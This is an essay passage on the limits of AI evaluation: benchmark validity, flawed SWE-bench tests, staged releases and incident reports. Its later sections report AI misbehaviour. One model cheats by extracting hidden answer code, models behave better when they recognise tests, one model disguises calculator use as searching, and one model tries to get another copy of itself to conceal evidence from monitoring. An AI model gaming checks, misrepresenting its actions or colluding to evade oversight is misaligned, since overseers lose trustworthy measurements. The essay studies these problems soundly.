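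Angell and colleagues used extreme value theory to predict the highest risk among unseen queries, and the predictions were accurate. Their test was easier than the one by Jones and colleagues. They split 7,725 reworded requests at random, using 30% to make the forecast and 70% to check it, so the second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first and probably contained rewordings of the same requests.

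Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, instead define an artificial distribution of prompts, which a program generates from random numbers. They estimate the probability of a rare behaviour, such as an extremely long answer, in stages. At each stage they keep the prompts with the most extreme results and generate similar prompts whose results are at least as extreme. If each of three stages keeps one tenth of the prompts, and 30% of the final prompts produce the behaviour, its estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 0.03%.

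This can take as few as 200 tests and doesn't require access to the model's parameters. But the result depends on the distribution of prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of how often the behaviour will occur in real use. Their method is better suited to comparing models on the same prompts.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proposes fine-tuning the model so that forecasts of its most extreme risks become more accurate, instead of changing the forecasting method.

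### Narrowing the use or measuring it after release

Developers who can't test an open-ended use thoroughly can narrow it. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) observes that no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim of dependability has to be explicit. The retailer might claim only that its sorter works on English complaints of up to 200 words about products in its catalogue. It could then draw its test set from such complaints and send all others to staff.

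A filter still has to select the complaints that qualify, and it needs testing too. A program can count words reliably, but it may not detect that a complaint about a kettle is really a threat of legal action. Narrowing what a system accepts also makes it less useful. The loss may be small for a complaint sorter, but much of a general assistant's value lies in handling requests that its developers never planned for.

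The alternative is to accept incomplete coverage, release the system and measure its failures in use. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, combines simulation with live evaluation for its customer-service agents. Engineers can simulate 100 conversations in under ten minutes, and they have caught problems such as failed tool calls this way. By the rule of three, 100 clean conversations are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 3%, so the bank decides what to deploy based on results with real customers. The simulations also use imitations of any tools that would change something, so side effects and stored data remain untested until real customers use the agent.

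Measurement after release uses the actual operational profile and can include far more cases than any test set, but the failures it counts have already affected people. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some systems could have less stringent requirements early in their working life, which they regard as a social and political decision about acceptable risk. Less stringent requirements seem reasonable when the failures are misrouted complaints, which staff can redirect, but are much harder to defend when a single failure could kill someone.

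Developers can also start with a narrow use and widen it as evidence accumulates. The retailer could begin with delivery complaints and have staff check every decision. If the first 3,000 are all correct, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.1%, and the retailer could stop checking delivery complaints and add billing complaints. For a failure that must never happen, no practical number of error-free uses is enough to rule it out. If a complaint-handling agent must never delete customer records, the retailer shouldn't give it permission to delete them. That protection doesn't depend on how the agent behaves in untested situations, although the engineers still have to check that the permissions work.

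## Differences between the test and real use

More tests narrow the margin of error in a score, but they can't correct a test that measures the wrong thing. Suppose the retailer's archive records the department that first received each complaint, not the one that eventually solved the problem, and staff sent 6% of complaints to the wrong place. A sorter that learns to copy the staff exactly will score 100%. After 30,000 such results, the rule of three puts its rate of disagreement with the records below 0.01%, yet it still misroutes 6% of complaints. (These figures are invented.)

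### What a benchmark stands for

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that no benchmark can represent a general ability such as "language understanding". The title refers to a children's book in which a Sesame Street character visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

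Researchers treated GLUE, a set of English tasks, as a general test of language understanding. Its designers chose the tasks from 30 proposals by colleagues, partly on practical grounds such as licensing. In a 2011 version of the image dataset ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India.

An average over GLUE's tasks describes only those tasks, because nobody has a list of everything people do with language from which to draw a sample. A poll of 1,000 voters, by contrast, can describe a whole country because the pollster draws them from a known population.

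A score can still predict something useful without measuring a general ability. For example, Miller and colleagues found that models with higher ordinary accuracy usually did better on shifted data too. Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful, but want them to cover specific, well-defined tasks. For broader questions they recommend other methods, including test suites like CheckList, error analysis and ablation. They also repeat Kiri Wagstaff's objection that averaging accuracy across datasets ignores how much accuracy each task needs. An accuracy of 80% may be enough for telling irises apart, but judging whether a mushroom is safe to eat requires 99% or more.

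### Tests that reject correct answers

Even a narrowly defined task can have a faulty test. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a bug and the project's code, and has to write a fix that passes a set of tests it can't see. OpenAI created this version in 2024, after three engineers reviewed each candidate problem to filter out faulty ones.

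The filtering of SWE-bench Verified missed many flawed problems. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned, so a working fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior the description hadn't asked for. For example, one description covered a single fault, but the tests covered three.

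The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3, and amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. If the other 418 are sound, a model that can't guess the missing details would score at most about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so little room was left for real improvement.

The audit was also more likely to find tests that were too strict than too lenient. A test that accepts wrong solutions makes a problem easier to pass, which would tend to keep that problem out of the 138 audited problems. Auditing a random sample of passed problems would show how common lenient tests are among them.

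Some models could pass the faulty tests because they had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score. While working on one of them, it recalled the project's release notes, which mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about the benchmark for up to 15 turns per problem, and all three reproduced details of some published fixes. Having seen the answers helps most on faulty problems because their descriptions leave out information the model needs.

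OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. According to NeuronFeed, OpenAI later audited it too and found serious faults in about 30% of its 731 public problems.

### How to score cheating

A test with sound problems can still produce very different results under different scoring rules, as happened when a good restaurant recommendation failed because it didn't name its files. The research organisation METR (2026) ran into an extreme case when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

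GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
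| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which suits a customer who wants the task done properly. But this may underestimate the model's ability, since a model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts where the model cheated left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

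METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors. METR also believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A clearer rule might therefore have given a more useful estimate than any scoring method chosen afterwards.

### Answers with no single correct form

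The complaint sorter has to choose one of four departments, so marking its answers is easy. If the retailer replaces it with an agent that writes to customers, hundreds of replies may be equally good. Most of these would fail a test that requires them to match a reference answer. A test that only checks whether a reply mentions refunds would pass "we never give refunds".

Hidden tests, such as those in SWE-bench, are meant to solve this problem for software by checking what a program does instead of how it looks. OpenAI concludes from its audit that good tests must ignore unimportant details and resist shortcuts. These aims conflict because loosening a test to accept more correct solutions usually makes it accept more wrong ones too. For GDPVal, a benchmark of professional work, OpenAI instead uses trained reviewers to grade each answer as a whole, which takes much more labour.

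Multiple-choice questions have a single correct answer, but they change the task. A model may choose the safe option from a list but write something unsafe when it composes its own answer, or the reverse. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats. It also warns that testing a model through direct requests misrepresents its safety as an agent with tools. It recommends testing each model in every format in which developers intend to use it.

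Some judgements also need information that isn't in the answer. To decide whether a model deceived a user, the graders used by Williams and colleagues read the model's private reasoning as well as its reply. Outside researchers usually can't see that reasoning. When the graders didn't see it either, forecasts of misaligned behaviour were wrong by an average factor of 3.1 instead of 2.5. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.115), and the reasoning probably matters more for some kinds of misbehaviour than others.

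### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in the two. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's behaviour in real conversations with its behaviour in a range of standard tests, including coding problems, mathematics questions and alignment tests (tests for behaviour such as scheming or reward hacking). They measured three things:

| | Standard tests | Real conversations |
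|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| The model reasons about how others are overseeing or scoring it | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |
| The model's reasoning says that this is an alignment test | 1.20% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |

The first row shows that the model can recognise tests, but not that it does so while taking them. The separate copy relied mainly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from people trying out the model or doing homework.

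Tests can greatly understate how often a model misbehaves if it behaves better when it suspects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of conversations when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 99% of tests and 5% of real conversations, it will misbehave in 0.01% of tests and 0.95% of real conversations, or 95 times as often. This is a worst case because it assumes that suspecting a test always stops the model from misbehaving.

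The evidence so far suggests a smaller effect. Apollo Research tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release and couldn't rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to its awareness of being tested (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. Anthropic had seen only modest effects on behaviour, but said the trend deserved close attention.

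### Suppressing the recognition of tests

To measure the effect directly, Anthropic's researchers have suppressed the internal representation of being tested and run the tests again, which is a form of the ablation inside a trained network described earlier. According to Hua, a researcher who has worked on a similar project, they did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by first finding patterns of internal activity that distinguish tests from real situations. They found these partly by comparing the model's activity on pairs of statements such as "the following is a fictional scenario" and "the following is a real scenario". They then weakened the patterns while the model worked. The patterns associated with tests had become more active during the later stages of training.

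Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that with the patterns weakened, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more often. Later models gave similar results. Claude Opus 4.6 became somewhat more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from an application's developer, but its other behaviour changed little. hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness* describes the same result for Claude Mythos Preview, with little effect on deception or the pursuit of power. Even with the patterns weakened, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did with them intact. Anthropic saw a slightly larger but still modest rise in deception with Claude Opus 4.7.

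An increase in misbehaviour shows that the suppressed patterns affect what this trained model does in these tests. It doesn't show that the model would behave this way in real use, because the same patterns may have other functions. The patterns in Sonnet 4.5 included one for "fake or suspicious content", which could also help a model notice a fraudulent request from a real user. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's version of this objection, which is that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, the model would also do this in real use.

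Repeating the suppression on real conversations, which the model rarely classifies as tests, would help decide between these explanations. If the model also becomes more willing to help with misuse there, the researchers have probably weakened its caution rather than its recognition of tests. They also need the controls described earlier for ablations inside a network, which here means weakening random patterns by the same amount and checking that the model still handles ordinary tasks.

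A small effect is also hard to interpret. thezvi reports that the suppression made Opus 4.6 say less about being tested but had much less effect on awareness that it didn't express, so the model may still have recognised the tests. Unless researchers can confirm that this recognition is gone, they can't use the experiment to put an upper limit on how much it changes the model's behaviour.

### Comparing test results with results in use

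Test designers can avoid some of these problems by starting from real conversations. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write new replies in real conversations from its own use, and all three measures of test recognition stayed within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use. They also compared their forecasts for new models with forecasts from Challenging Prompts, a more traditional test made up of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave.

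The researchers looked at kinds of misbehaviour whose actual rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, and checked whether each test had predicted the direction of the change. Replayed conversations predicted it correctly in 92% of cases and Challenging Prompts in 54%, which is close to chance. These percentages match 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13, so the comparison may be small. Still, a test made of difficult cases can easily mislead in this way, because a new model may improve on the prompts the old one failed and get worse on others.

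Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates how accurate the predictions were, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. A forecast that nothing would change could also have a high correlation.

The age of the conversations also matters. Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and they correctly forecast which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. The result is useful to researchers without access to a company's private logs, but the errors are large.

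The rate of misbehaviour in real use also changes after a model is released, so a forecast that is right in the first week can be wrong in the tenth. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than it changed from that model to the next. Changes to the instructions that OpenAI gives its models may explain part of this variation.

Agents are harder to test realistically because their actions depend on files and services that change. In an experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the results of the agent's commands. They had a second model judge which session was real. At first, it picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model had access to the original session, a copy of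 the code, a database of past results and read-only versions of online services. The researchers also tested these additions separately, which is an ablation of the test environment rather than the agent, and each seemed to help.

A realistic test can still give inaccurate forecasts. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, the estimated rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. They also forecast rates for the newer GPT-5.5, but didn't compare those forecasts with how it later behaved.

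### Trials, staged releases and incident reports

In a trial with real users, people bring their own problems and respond in their own way. The retailer could send a random half of its complaints through the new sorter and the rest through the old one, then compare how long customers wait for a solution. The new sorter might be more accurate and still cause longer waits, for instance if staff trust it too much and stop redirecting the complaints it gets wrong. Testing on a held-out set can't reveal this because it doesn't involve staff using the sorter.

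Trials can also reveal errors that a benchmark doesn't cover. Researchers who examined more than 300,000 real medical interactions found clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers from models with strong benchmark scores. To find out whether patients are better or worse off, researchers also need a comparison group that gets its advice elsewhere. Trials expose people to these errors, so researchers need a way to catch serious ones before anyone acts on them.

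In a staged release, a developer gives the system to a small group first and widens access if nothing goes wrong. The size of each stage limits which failures the developer is likely to see. In the calculator hacking mentioned earlier, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. At GPT-5.4's rate of 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, a stage of 1,000 replies would have about a 30% chance of containing a case, and a stage of 10,000 about a 97% chance. For a failure that happens once in ten million conversations, even a stage of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing one.

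Someone also has to notice the failure, and a user who gets the right sum has little reason to check whether the model really searched. Williams and colleagues found that their automated audit of replayed conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. This is encouraging, but the result covers only one fairly common behaviour, which they already knew about when they ran the audit.

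Incident reports can describe failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI monitors its staff's use of new models and shared incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol with METR. In some, the model had tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Such reports don't give a failure rate, because they rarely include the number of successful uses and they omit failures that nobody noticed or reported. If reports about the retailer's sorter double this month, the sorter may have got worse, or the retailer may have added a button for reporting mistakes.

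A fall in reports is just as ambiguous. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared these incidents, since its monitoring would probably catch more serious misbehaviour too. But much less misbehaviour in future models would worry METR more, because the models might have learned to hide it from the monitoring. More tests before release can't settle this, and METR points out that outside testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.
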